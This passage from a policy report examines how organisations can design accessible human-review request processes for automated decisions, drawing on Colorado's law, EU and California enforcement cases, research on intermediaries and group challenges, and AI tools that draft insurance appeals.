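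Others could copy how the tribunal handles the same problem. If staff think an application falls outside the tribunal's powers, they tell the applicant, who can either withdraw and get a refund or explain why the tribunal does have the power and have a tribunal member decide. In 2024/2025 the tribunal refused to accept 207 applications, about 3%. It closed another 286 disputes without resolving them, some for the same reason, so the Solution Explorer does not catch every misdirected claim.

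A company could likewise tell the person why it thinks the right does not apply, let them reply, and have someone else make the final decision. It should also name any other way to challenge the decision. Often the quickest response is to review the decision anyway. If a recruiter had overlooked the applicant's earlier job without using any software, the applicant might have no right to a review under the act, but the company would still have rejected a qualified candidate. Checking her employment dates would take less time than writing a letter to explain a refusal.

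The right may also apply to only part of a request. If a person in Colorado asks a bank to "correct my risk score", the bank can refuse the correction because the right to correction doesn't cover scores. But it should treat the message as a request for review, since that is plainly what the person wants.

### Listed grounds or free text

*Contestability* argues that people must be able to raise a material objection, not just be invited to appeal. They do this on the third screen, which can offer a list of grounds or an empty text box.

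A list of possible reasons helps people who do not know what counts as one. It also lets the organisation count the answers. If forty applicants choose "you left something out" in a month, the organisation should check how the tool reads applications. But a list can miss the real objection or tempt people to pick the nearest option. Few lists would cover the objections to automation itself that Vaccaro and colleagues recorded.

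An empty text box lets people raise any objection, but it is hard to fill in for someone who writes slowly or feels intimidated. It also encourages people to tell the organisation more than it needs to know, including about their health.

It usually makes sense to offer a list of grounds followed by an optional text box. For decisions with a simple main reason, the form can do better by showing the recorded fact and asking whether it is right. An applicant who sees "We recorded 4 months of relevant experience" and chooses "No" has given a ground without having to classify it. Showing every input would be unwieldy for a model with two hundred of them, but the form could show the few that mattered most and link to the others.

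People who say the recorded facts are right can go on to the list:

| What the person can choose | What the form asks next | Where the reviewer might start |
|---|---|---|
| You left something out | What did we miss? | The original application or file |
| You applied the rule wrongly | Which rule, and how should it apply? | The criterion and how the tool applied it |
| My situation is unusual | What should we know about it? | Evidence that the tool could not use |
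| You treated me unfairly because of who I am | What makes you think so? | Similar cases with different outcomes |
| Something else, or I don't know | Tell us in your own words (optional) | The whole file |

A person can choose any of these options without diagnosing the software. The August draft distinguished between a tool that had malfunctioned, which might need fixing and running again, and one that lacked important information or met an unusual case, which required a person to look at the evidence. It left the reviewer to decide which applied. The applicant can tell that her earlier job is missing, but she cannot know whether the tool dropped it by mistake or by design.

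The reviewer also should not treat her choice as binding. In a British Columbia dispute over alterations to a condominium unit, the owner initially indicated to the tribunal that it had made all of them, but other evidence showed that a previous owner had made some. The provincial supreme court set aside the tribunal's decision in 2024, finding, among other faults, that the tribunal should have asked about the discrepancy. The court expected a decision-maker to be more actively involved when the parties had no lawyers. People filling in a review form rarely have lawyers either, so the reviewer should ask about a wrong tick rather than refuse the request because of it.

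### Required or optional evidence

A reviewer with the right document can often decide the case the first time, and requiring evidence also discourages people from inventing facts. But a compulsory upload stops anyone who does not have the document yet from requesting a review. The organisation also often has the information already, such as an earlier job that the applicant listed on her original application.

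If the company demands proof of employment only from people who ask for a review, it also holds them to a higher standard than the people the tool ranked highly, who got interviews based on their applications and weren't asked for payslips. The company could check her employment dates later, when it checks everybody else's.

The August draft let organisations require documents for a correction if they needed them to decide what was accurate, but they had to explain why and could use the documents for nothing else. If the data came from someone other than the person and the organisation had nothing to support the data, the person's word was enough. For example, a tenant could correct a data broker's unsupported claim that she had once damaged a flat, without having to prove that she hadn't.

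The evidence field should normally be optional. The form can suggest the one or two documents most likely to settle the ground for review the person chose, such as a payslip for work missing from the record or a letter closing an investigation. It should accept a phone photograph and let people send the request now and the document later. If the reviewer needs a particular document, they can ask for it by name.

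Letting people send evidence later also reduces the need to save drafts. The tribunal saves people's progress so that they can take a break, which makes sense for a long legal application. With a five-minute form, a person who saves a draft may think they have sent it. If the form saves drafts, the company should state plainly on the page that it has not received anything yet, and the personal link should bring the person back to where they stopped.

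### Confirming identity

How much proof of identity to ask for depends on what an impostor could do. An impostor who asked for a review would cause the company to look at the applicant's case again, which might even help her. But one who obtained her full file could learn where she lives and what an assessment inferred about her. Asking for a review and asking for the file therefore need different identity checks, even though they may be part of the same request.

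| What the person wants to do | What an impostor could gain | A proportionate check |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which tool the organisation used | Nothing private | None |
| Ask for a review | A needless review | A personal link, or a reference and one known detail |
| Correct a record | A false entry in someone's file | The same, with a message to the address on file before the change |
| See the data behind the decision | Private facts | A code sent to the phone or email on file; an existing login for health or financial data |
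| Change where the result or a payment goes | The result or the money | An existing login, or a call to the number on file |

The August draft broadly supported this approach. It required organisations to run a commercially reasonable identity check on everyone who exercised a right, taking account of the sensitivity of the data, the harm that improper access could do and the cost to the organisation. But it banned identity checks on people who only wanted information about the tool. Organisations had to use data they already held where possible, delete anything extra they collected for the check, and not charge for it. If they insisted on a notarised statement, they had to pay for the notary.

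When a request begins with a decision notice, the choice is mostly between an existing login and a personal link. A login gives better protection, and a bank's customers use theirs every week. It fails when the decision closed the account or when the person last logged in two years ago. A link sent to the address on file needs no password, and using it shows that the person can read messages sent there. That is probably enough for a review request from a job applicant. But people forward emails, and some families share an inbox, so the link alone should not open the full file.

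A link that works only once can fail because some email security software opens links automatically to scan them, which would use up the link before the person saw it. The link can instead work until a stated date, with an offer to send a new one to the same address after that. An employer that dismisses someone also has to send the link somewhere other than their work email, which they can no longer read.

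If an identity check fails, the organisation should keep the request and tell the person how to fix the problem. The August draft required organisations to tell people when they could not confirm their identity and how to remedy this, but let them wait to act on the request until they could confirm it. There has to be some limit on how often an organisation can ask for more proof. The Facebook user who sent three forms of identification and never recovered her account would have been better off with a clear list of what was needed at the start.

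A review form can usually put any extra check after the person has given their ground for review and their evidence. If they then get stuck, the company still knows that someone objected and why.

### Needs, checking and sending

On the next screen, people can say whether they need anything to take part, such as another language, a different format or a helper who can speak for them. This adds a page to the form, but if the company waits for people to mention their needs, its first message after the request might be one they cannot read. Answering should be optional, and the company should ask what the person needs without asking for a diagnosis. Only people who have to act on the answer should see it.

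The form is also a good place to ask about anything due to happen before the organisation replies, such as a tenant's move or a patient's operation. Staff need to know the date to consider pausing the decision in time.

The last screen before sending shows all the answers together. The DWP Design System's *Check answers*, from the British government department that handles benefits, describes a screen that summarises a person's choices and lets them change any one. The extra page is a reasonable objection on a form with three answers. On a longer form, it gives the person a chance to catch a mistake such as a wrong year, which could otherwise send the reviewer looking for the wrong job. Each answer needs its own "change" link that returns the person to the summary afterwards, so they can fix one mistake without going through the whole form again.

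The button's label should describe its action, for instance "Send my request". The form should not include a stern declaration about the penalties for false statements, because it would mostly frighten honest people, and the company can already reject a candidate who lies.

### The applicant's completed form

The applicant opens her personal link on her phone on the evening of 4 March 2027, the day after the company sent the notice. She completes the form like this:

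| Step | Question on the screen | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Are you writing about this decision? Scheduling Coordinator, 1 March 2027 | Yes |
| What she wants | What would you like us to do? Choose as many as you like. | Look at the decision again. Correct something about me. |
| Ground | We recorded 4 months of relevant experience. The job requires at least 12. Is 4 months right? | No |
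| | What should it say? | 15 months |
| | What did we miss or get wrong? One sentence is enough. | You left out my last job, November 2025 to September 2025. It's on my application. |
| Evidence | Do you want to add a document? (optional) We have your application, and you can send more later. | Not now |
| Identity | We will reply to the email address where we sent your notice. Can you still use it? | Yes |
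| Needs | Do you need anything from us, such as another language or format? (optional) | Please don't phone before 5pm, I'm at work. |
| | Will anything happen soon that we should know about? (optional) | Interviews start on 22 March |
| Check | Please check your answers. | She changes "September 2025" to "September 2026". |
| Send | Send my request | She sends it. |

She has written about thirty words and uploaded nothing. She did not have to choose between a correction and a review, or mention the Colorado act.

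The company's system turns her answers into two linked tasks. A staff member compares the record with her application and corrects four months to fifteen. A reviewer then receives the corrected record, the original application, her sentence about the missing job and the date of the first interview. The system also records that the tool left out an earlier job, so staff can check the other applications for the same fault.

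## Designs that obstruct requests, and the cases against them

The applicant's form took her a few minutes. A company could formally give her the same right to human review, with all the same parts in the request process, and still make sure that few people finished, for example by putting the link at the bottom of a long privacy page or closing her request because she missed an email.

Regulators call such designs "dark patterns" or "deceptive design patterns", although many of them obstruct people without deceiving anyone. The main ones look like this:

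| Design | How the applicant might meet it | Nearest European category |
|---|---|---|
| Buried link | The review link is in small grey type below the company's address | Hidden in plain sight |
| Dead end | The link opens a deleted page, or her message goes to an inbox nobody reads | Dead end |
| Circular help pages | A help article sends her to a chatbot, which sends her back to the article | Privacy maze |
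| Excess identity checks | She has to upload a passport to ask about a job she applied for by email | Longer than necessary |
| More steps to object than to accept | Withdrawing her application takes one tap, and asking for a review takes fifteen | Longer than necessary |
| No room for explanation or evidence | An "Appeal" button sends a request with nothing attached | None that fits well |
| Automatic closure | The company drops her request because she did not click a link in a second email | None that fits well |

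The European categories come from guidelines on deceptive design in social media, adopted in 2023 by the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators. The six categories cover designs that overload people with requests or options, lead them to overlook data protection, stir their emotions or nudge them visually, obstruct them, confuse them with an inconsistent interface, or leave them unsure what is happening.

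The board wrote the guidelines mostly with account settings and consent in mind, which probably explains why the last two rows have no good match. Someone who contests a decision has to argue their case, unlike someone who switches off a tracking setting. The guidelines interpret the GDPR and are not law themselves, but they are a useful checklist for a review form because the GDPR requires organisations to make it easy for people to use their rights.

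### The legal tests

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform can break this rule without meaning to, since the act's recitals describe dark patterns by their purpose or effect. Because the distortion or impairment must be material, one needless click would probably not break the rule, but a form that most people abandon might.

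The article applies only to online platforms, and not to practices that the GDPR or EU law on unfair commercial practices already covers. An employer that hid its review link would therefore have to answer for it under the GDPR.

Article 20 of the same act is more specific about appeals against content moderation. It requires the complaint system to be easy to access and user-friendly, and to help people submit precise and adequately substantiated complaints. An "Appeal" button alone does not meet the last requirement, even if it is easy to find.

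California's regulations require "symmetry in choice", meaning that the path to an option that protects privacy more cannot be longer, harder or slower than the path to one that protects it less. From January 2027, the same standard applies to requests to opt out of automated decisions.

### Meta's reporting and appeal tools

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In October 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). One finding concerned the tools for reporting illegal content, and another the tools for appealing moderation decisions.

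People using Meta's reporting tool needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content, had to explain why it was illegal, and met prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The appeal tool had nearly the opposite fault, because users whose posts Meta had removed could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence.

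RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported that Meta disagreed with any suggestion that it had broken the act. According to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, an EU official told reporters that Meta demanded more information than the law required and that the Commission had received "hundreds of complaints" about its platforms. That is not many complaints for services of that size. The click count is better evidence because anyone can check it.

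On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta, made them legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission never reached a final decision on whether the old tools were unlawful, and Meta avoided a fine.

Under the commitments, people will be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks and choose from common categories, such as fraud, instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta will fill in the web address and the user's name for people who are signed in, and remove the prompts about lawyers. Appeals will include a text box and accept up to three files. The two-click limit applies only to reaching the tool, so completing a report may still take longer.

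Three days later, the European Commission also objected to Meta's handling of scam advertisements, complaining in part that users lacked adequate tools for reporting them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### California's cases over request forms

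California regulators have settled several cases about requests to stop a business selling or sharing personal data. None was about human review. A person doesn't have to give a reason to opt out, so a regulator might well accept a few more questions on a review form than on an opt-out form. But the faults in these cases, such as needless identity checks and requests that expire, could also defeat a review request.

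The case against Honda is the most detailed. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) describes a single web form for five kinds of request, one of which was opting out of automated decisions. Everyone had to fill in at least eight fields, including their full address and phone number, although Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find a person in its database. Turning off advertising cookies took two clicks, one more than turning them back on.

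The agency objected to the identity checks on requests to stop the sale of data and to limit the use of sensitive data, reasoning that an impostor could do little or no harm by making one. It made no finding about the automated-decision option on the same form, but its reasoning applies equally to a request that only asks for review.

In less than three months of 2023, the agency counted 119 people who had to give too much information and 20 whose requests Honda refused because of the checks. Another 14 had to confirm directly with Honda that they had authorised someone to act for them. Honda paid $632,500, including $382,500 for its conduct towards these 153 people. That works out to $2,500 per person, the basic maximum for an unintentional violation under California's law. A company that receives thousands of requests could have to pay much more for the same eight fields.

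Honda also had to separate its forms, add a "Reject All" button, retrain its staff and have a user experience designer evaluate how people submitted requests. It did not admit liability and neither admitted nor denied the findings about its forms. In *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency credited the company's early cooperation.

Ford's case in March 2026 is the clearest example of automatic closure. After a person submitted the opt-out form, Ford emailed them a link to verify their address. If they did not click it, Ford left the request unprocessed until it expired, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The fine was $375,703, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026). People who had filled in the form could reasonably think they had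 finished. An organisation that wants to confirm an email address can start processing the request before the person clicks the link, and use the click to confirm where to send updates.

PlayOn, which sells digital tickets for school sports, shows that an organisation can receive requests without acting on them. It accepted opt-outs through a toll-free number and an email address, which gave it the two methods the regulations require. But it did not apply those requests to the tracking technology on its own websites, and instead pointed people to opt-outs run by the industry, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026). PlayOn paid $1.1 million, though the case also covered other failings.

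Three settlements in autumn 2026 show that enforcement is continuing:

- Lyft had no way to opt out inside its app, where its customers book their rides. It agreed to add one and to pay $1.8 million, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). The state described the company's existing process as "cumbersome", as reported in Law360's *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'*.
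- Polaris settled for $910,986 over email verification and ignored browser signals. It also had a "Decline All" button that still set off a Meta tracker when the agency tested it, as De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, reports.
- Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that included "unnecessary friction" in opting out. Under the decision in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), it must now test every quarter that its request methods work.

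Most of these penalties covered several violations, and only Honda's order breaks down the sum, so most of the totals do not show how much a regulator would fine a company for a bad form alone.

### Obstruction or poor design

Some of these companies may have built their forms badly by accident. The California agency accepted that Ford "didn't intend" to make people verify their identities, but said it would pursue violations "regardless of intent", as Mondaq reported. That seems right, because a request that expires is equally useless to the person who made it whether or not the company intended it to expire.

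Honda's form looks like a mistake that a careful team could easily make. A company that puts every kind of request on one form may apply the strictest identity check to all of them. Anyone who builds a single intake process, as Colorado's August draft required, runs the same risk. A company can still use one form if the identity check depends on the type of request the person chooses.

Intent still matters for the penalty and for how to fix the problem. California's basic maximum penalty rises from $2,500 to $7,500 for an intentional violation. A company can repair a broken link in an afternoon, but if it rewards managers for receiving few review requests, it will probably replace each obstacle with another.

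Outsiders can rarely read a company's internal emails to learn whether it obstructs review requests on purpose, but they can compare the review page with the company's other pages. Careless design should sometimes make it hard to pay a bill or accept an offer too. If those pages always work and the review page often fails, carelessness is a poor explanation. Outsiders can also check whether the company fixes a fault after someone reports it. Under California's regulations, an interface that unintentionally impairs people's choices may still count as a dark pattern if the business knows about the effect and doesn't fix it.

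Organisations can fairly defend some of these steps, since identity checks prevent fraud and a reviewer needs to know what to look for. But they should be able to name the particular step and the harm it prevents. Honda, for example, could not justify requiring a postal address to stop selling someone's data just by citing "security".

### Counting the steps

An organisation can audit its own process by counting what it takes to request a review and what it takes to accept the decision. The tester starts with the decision notice on a phone, logged out of any account, and stops when the organisation confirms that it has the request. There are four counts:

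- Clicks: every tap, including cookie banners and password resets.
- Required fields: every answer the form insists on, with a mark beside each one the organisation already holds.
- Documents: every file the person must supply, including any they would have to ask someone else for.
- Minutes: the whole time from notice to confirmation, with waits for emailed codes noted separately.

Suppose a bank's tool approves $5,000 of the $12,000 that a customer asked to borrow. The customer can accept the smaller loan or ask for a review. These invented figures show how an audit might come out:

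| | Accept the $5,000 | Ask for a review now | The least a review request needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Required fields | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Documents | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Minutes | 1 | 25 | 3 |

Asking for a review takes twelve more clicks than accepting the decision. Four are unavoidable, because the customer has to say what is wrong. The other eight come from the bank's design, and the bank should justify or remove each one. Filling in the last column requires judgement, so the person who designed the form shouldn't be the only one to do it.

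The four counts are better kept separate than added into one score, because a document that only a former employer can provide may stop more people than ten extra clicks.

Comparing the effort of requesting a review with the effort of accepting a decision doesn't work when people accept by doing nothing. The applicant could accept her rejection with no clicks, so every review form would fail. A fairer comparison is with a task the company wants people to finish, such as applying for the job. If she applied in ten minutes with one document, the company needs a good explanation for a review request that takes forty minutes and three documents.

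A process can also have low counts and still be useless. Meta's old appeal tool would have done well on fields and documents because it had no text box and no way to attach files. The tester should therefore check that people can give a reason and attach evidence. She should then submit a test request, ignore every email she gets about it, and check a week later whether the request is still open and has reached someone who can act on it. This would catch a process like Ford's or PlayOn's, which would pass if the tester stopped after pressing "Send".

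Checking whether people can find a request link takes more than one tester. *California Consumer Privacy Act: Are Consumers' Digital Rights Protected?* (2020) describes a study in which Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had 543 Californians ask 214 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, to stop selling their information. On 42.5% of the sites, at least one of three testers could not find the link for making the request. On 12.6%, none of the three could. Testers therefore disagreed on roughly 30% of the sites, where the result of a single-tester audit would have depended on who did the testing.

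Finding the link did not always help. Burdensome or broken processes stopped people from opting out about 14% of the time, and in 46% of cases people were left waiting or unsure what had happened to their request. The study took place in the law's first year, when many companies were still building their forms, so the failure rates may have been higher than they would be now. But its volunteers probably cared more about privacy than most people do, which suggests that ordinary customers would have struggled more.

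The people who built a review form are poor testers of it because they already know where the link is. A company could instead ask three staff from unrelated departments to find the form starting from a real rejection email, and record the longest and shortest routes they take. It should repeat the test whenever it changes its website or recruitment software, because a redesign can break the link in notices it has already sent.

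## Help for people who cannot manage the form alone

Removing needless steps does not help someone who cannot use a web form at all. Suppose the company also rejected a warehouse worker who applied for the same scheduling job. He has six years of relevant experience, but the tool dropped his earlier jobs and recorded only three months. He speaks English well but reads it slowly. He shares a phone with his brother, and they often run out of data before the month ends. His case is as good as the first applicant's, but he may never start the form.

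| Who has trouble | Where the form fails them | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A blind person who uses a screen reader | Buttons have no text labels, or the page times out | A form that meets the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual international standard, and a phone number |
| Someone who knows little of the language | They cannot tell that the message offers a review | A line in their language with a number for an interpreter |
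| Someone without steady internet access | The page does not load, or the link expires before they get to a library | A phone call or a paper form |
| Someone who reads or writes poorly | They leave the text box empty | A member of staff who writes down what they say |
| Someone in a crisis, such as an eviction | They do not open the message | A helper who can act for them, and time to add evidence later |

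A form can also fail people who read it easily but whose circumstances do not fit its questions. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Turning noise into signal*, a report on digital welfare systems, describes a man whom the authorities advised to apply for benefits as a single parent and add his wife's details later. The couple became very anxious because leaving her out might have counted as fraud. If every page of a review form included a phone number, people in this position could ask for help before sending an answer they know is incomplete.

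### Phone, post and help in person

The simplest alternative is a phone call in which a staff member opens the same web form, asks the questions, types the answers and reads them back before submitting the form. The caller gets the same reference and deadline as anyone else. The warehouse worker could finish in five minutes by saying "you left out my old jobs". The number should be free, and people should be able to text it to request a callback.

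Post suits people who want to keep a paper record or who find phone calls difficult. The company can enclose a prepaid envelope and a one-page form that already identifies the decision. Letters are slow, so people facing a close deadline should be able to register the request by phone and post the details afterwards.

In-person help costs more, but Deshpande and Li's study of office closures suggests that some people with valid claims depend on it. A bank or a benefits agency can offer it at its counters. An employer without public premises could arrange it with a job centre or a library.

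Staff who help someone request a review are helping that person challenge the staff's own employer. They should write down the person's words without improving or softening them, and let the person decide whether a request is worth making. They should not review the case afterwards.

The company should accept requests in any language and have them translated. Machine translation is usually good enough for a statement like "you left out my last job", but a wrong date or a missing "not" could change the result, so someone who knows both languages should check any passage the decision depends on. A relative can interpret if the person wants that, but relatives are a poor default for decisions about health or debt, which people may not want to discuss in front of their children.

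### What intermediaries do

Many people need more than another channel for making a request. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala et al., 2024) examines how people challenged housing decisions. In villages near Chennai, families from the Irula, an Indigenous community, were applying for free land deeds. In two cities near Boston, people were trying to get or keep public housing and rent vouchers. The researchers interviewed 44 people, according to *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary by Harvard CRCS, one of the research centres involved. The interviewees included applicants, officials and intermediaries such as case managers, lawyers and charity workers. No algorithm made the decisions, but the obstacles would probably be much the same if one had.

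One woman near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, successfully appealed after the housing authority refused her priority status, but she still did not know why it had refused. Her case manager had understood the reason and guided her through the appeal. The woman told the researchers she would not appeal again, because she did not want to bother anybody. An explanation can therefore help even if only the helper understands it, but someone still has to persuade the person that objecting is acceptable.

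Intermediaries also know which facts matter. Disabled tenants in the United States can ask for a "reasonable accommodation", a change to the usual rules, without using that phrase. But one lawyer said agencies often miss the request when people describe their situation in other words. Another said that tenants without help may just apologise and promise that the problem won't happen again, while a lawyer would explain that the tenant is in treatment and describe what will change. Both tenants may have the same defence, so a reviewer who hears only an apology should ask what caused the problem.

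The Boston-area authorities generally gave people ten days to reply to a letter. After following up on her application for about a decade, one woman found that she was no longer on the waiting list. Staff told her only, "It's not here. Reapply." The authority sent its letters by certified mail, which requires a signature but does not help much if someone has moved. One employee waited a few extra days before sending a refusal to anyone living in a homeless shelter, and added a Google translation for people she knew did not speak English. These adjustments were sensible but depended on what she happened to know. An organisation can make them routine by recording people's needs when they first apply.

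Karusala and colleagues' interviews show that finding an intermediary is difficult. The housing authority enclosed contact details for legal services with its refusals, but people did not always call. Most local legal organisations concentrated on tenants who might lose their homes, and fewer helped people whose applications had failed. The researchers met many of the applicants through lawyers, case managers and a charity, so they probably heard less from people who never found help. The interviews also cannot show how much an intermediary improves someone's chances.

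*Making the Right to Human Review of AI Decisions Usable* suggests that a system could ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them. This is better than a list of phone numbers, because a frightened or busy person only has to say yes. It works only if advocates are available, so an organisation that makes many high-stakes decisions should expect to help fund the service without controlling its advice.

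### Letting someone else act

The warehouse worker might want an adviser at the job centre to deal with the company for him. If the company insists on a solicitor's letter or a notarised form, he will probably give up. In most cases one of these should be enough:

- He names the adviser on the form, or in a phone call after the usual identity check.
- He signs a short note that gives his name, the adviser's name and the decision. A photograph of it will do.
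- The adviser sends the request first, and the company asks him to confirm by replying to a message.

If he does not reply to that message, the company should still start the review. Insisting on confirmation first, as Honda did, defeats much of the purpose of having a representative. A guardian or someone with power of attorney may have to act without any confirmation, and can send a copy of the document that authorizes them.

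If it is too easy to make a request for someone else, a controlling partner could use one to find out about a person's health or income, and a claims firm could send requests nobody asked for. The company can limit the harm by treating permission to ask for a review separately from permission to see the file. It should also send the affected person a copy of every message, unless they ask it not to, and let them dismiss the representative at any time.

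A person may want help without handing over the whole case, so the form could let them choose whether the helper receives copies, answers questions or makes decisions for them. The EU's Platform Work Directive already allows workers' representatives to request reviews, so a delivery company needs some way to handle requests from representatives anyway.

### A view for advisers

Even confident people want someone on their side. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. They showed each person a fictional letter from the local authority, which said that an AI system had helped identify their home as an illegal holiday rental. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The researchers modelled the case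 on a system that Amsterdam had planned but had not deployed by January 2024.

Many participants wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. One asked for "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". All participants had university degrees and were used to digital services, so the study provides little direct evidence about the people in the table above. But if graduates felt outmatched by a city council, people with less education are unlikely to feel more secure.

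Everyone in the study first wanted to know why the system had identified them. Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how it worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Those with experience of fairness in AI wanted details of the model and its development. An organisation can meet both needs by giving the affected person a short explanation and letting an adviser see the technical details.

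Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, designed an interface with social counsellors, who help people deal with welfare agencies. The counsellors would use it to understand and contest the results of a system for detecting welfare fraud. The researchers analysed what counsellors needed to know, turned this into requirements, and designed and evaluated rough and detailed versions of the interface.

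The counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, simple explanations, written with thought for how a client might feel reading them. This matters in fraud cases, where a bare risk score can read like an accusation. Schmude and colleagues found that explanations could help counsellors identify reasons to object and discuss them with clients, and that a conversational format let counsellors ask follow-up questions. These tests do not show whether counsellors would win more cases with the interface.

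Advisers could also make better use of the counterfactual tests that Huang and Grote propose. A person with only a few queries may waste them on details that don't affect the decision. Huang and Grote compare the adviser to a doctor, who knows which parts of a patient's life to ask about. An adviser who had seen other rejections from the scheduling company would know to test the length of employment first.

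An adviser with thirty clients also needs a single list of their cases, with the next deadline for each. Each case should show the decision notice, the recorded facts, the criterion and everything either side has sent. The client should see the same information, so they can correct the adviser as well as the company. Each client has to give permission separately, and the adviser's access should end when the case does.

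### When one fault affects many people

The adviser at the job centre may notice that the company recorded only a few months of experience for four of her clients who each had years. If they file separate requests, four reviewers could each correct one record, perhaps without looking for a shared cause. In a group request, the clients could together ask the company whether the tool ignores earlier jobs.

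Participants in the study by Yurrita and colleagues mostly wanted to settle their own cases individually, but thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group. One said he would not try to discredit the AI if he were the only person he knew who had received the letter. Several similar errors are also better evidence of a fault in the system than a single error is.

Groups sometimes succeed where individuals have failed. Karusala and colleagues describe a woman near Chennai whose husband had disappeared. Officials repeatedly refused her and others in the same position a widow's benefit card because they had no death certificate. When they protested together, they attracted media attention and the district's senior official provided the cards immediately. In the Boston area, a lawyer was working with housing charities to find people rejected by an algorithmic tenant-screening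 tool, so that they could investigate it together.

Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that government agencies using fraud detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs. When the same fault affects many people, it makes little sense to wait for each of them to find it.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 experts to distinguish individual from collective challenges, and challenges in court from those outside it. A class action is a collective challenge in court. A group request for review would be a cheaper collective challenge outside court, but Colorado's act gives each person an individual right to review, so a company there could probably insist on separate requests.

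Insisting on a separate review for each person would often be unwise. Suppose a fault in the tool affected 300 people and each review took half an hour. Separate reviews would take 150 hours. If the company instead spent ten hours investigating the tool and then five minutes applying the answer to each person, it would need 35 hours.

Members of a group request should not see each other's files. Each should be able to add their own grounds, and losing on the common question should not end a claim that rests on other grounds. The company should not delay an urgent individual case while it investigates the tool. It should also look for affected people who never joined, such as the warehouse worker's brother, who may have received the same rejection without an adviser to help him.

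In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) gave explanations of an AI system to eight focus groups and twelve individuals, none of them AI experts. The groups could pool their knowledge, but how well they worked depended heavily on how members got on. People working alone concentrated better but missed out on discussion. An adviser could therefore give people the notice to read by themselves before a group meeting.

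### AI tools that draft appeals

People with no adviser increasingly ask an AI tool for help, and some of the most developed tools are for health insurance denials. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, analyses a patient's denial letter, searches the insurance policy and medical research, and drafts an appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New AI-powered programs offer help to patients stymied by insurance denials*. Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025) reported that it was free for patients and clinics. Another service, Claimable, charges $50 a case, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

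The evidence that these tools help people win appeals is mostly anecdotal. One clinical coordinator told NBC News that she began getting approvals within a day after switching to Counterforce, PYMNTS reported. In iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025), a patient sent an 11-page letter the tool had written, and her insurer approved her medication on the third appeal. The insurer said the letter had made no difference and a reviewer had previously overlooked her ADHD diagnosis. If that is right, and the insurer had told her what it thought was missing, a single sentence pointing to the diagnosis might have worked as well.

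A tool's advertised success rate should also be compared with the success rate of appeals made without it. Medicare Advantage insurers already reverse most of the refusals that people appeal, so a tool could have a high success rate there without improving anyone's letter. Its main benefit could be that more people appeal.

Accuracy varies a great deal with the task. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* checked 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 had written to request kidney treatments. Only one contained a false statement, and 27 used valid citations. But six had incorrect diagnostic codes, which could easily lead an insurer to refuse the request.

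Results were much worse in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on references about neurological intensive care. Of 300 references, 55% contained an error and 28% were to publications that did not exist. Newer models may do better, and a tool that retrieves real documents should invent fewer references. Someone without medical training will still struggle to spot a false one. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) warns that poor letter generators harm the most vulnerable people.

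Most requests for review need no citations. The warehouse worker is asking for a review because he had other jobs, and the greatest danger is that a chatbot will embellish them. An organisation can reduce this risk by asking for one sentence about what is wrong and telling people to check every date and fact in a draft. If a request contains an invented citation, the reviewer should disregard the citation and still check the employment record.

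Organisations could offer their own writing tool to explain the questions and translate the answers, but they would have the same conflict of interest as when their staff help by phone. The tool should not estimate a person's chances, because the organisation would save money if the estimate discouraged them from requesting a review.

### Longer letters and more of them

Public bodies in Britain complain of a build-up of complaints that people can now write with little effort, which TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* calls "AI clog". Sizov (2026), writing on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that a caseworker for a Labour MP said AI had played some part in half the emails her office received, and that those emails took longer to read and deal with.

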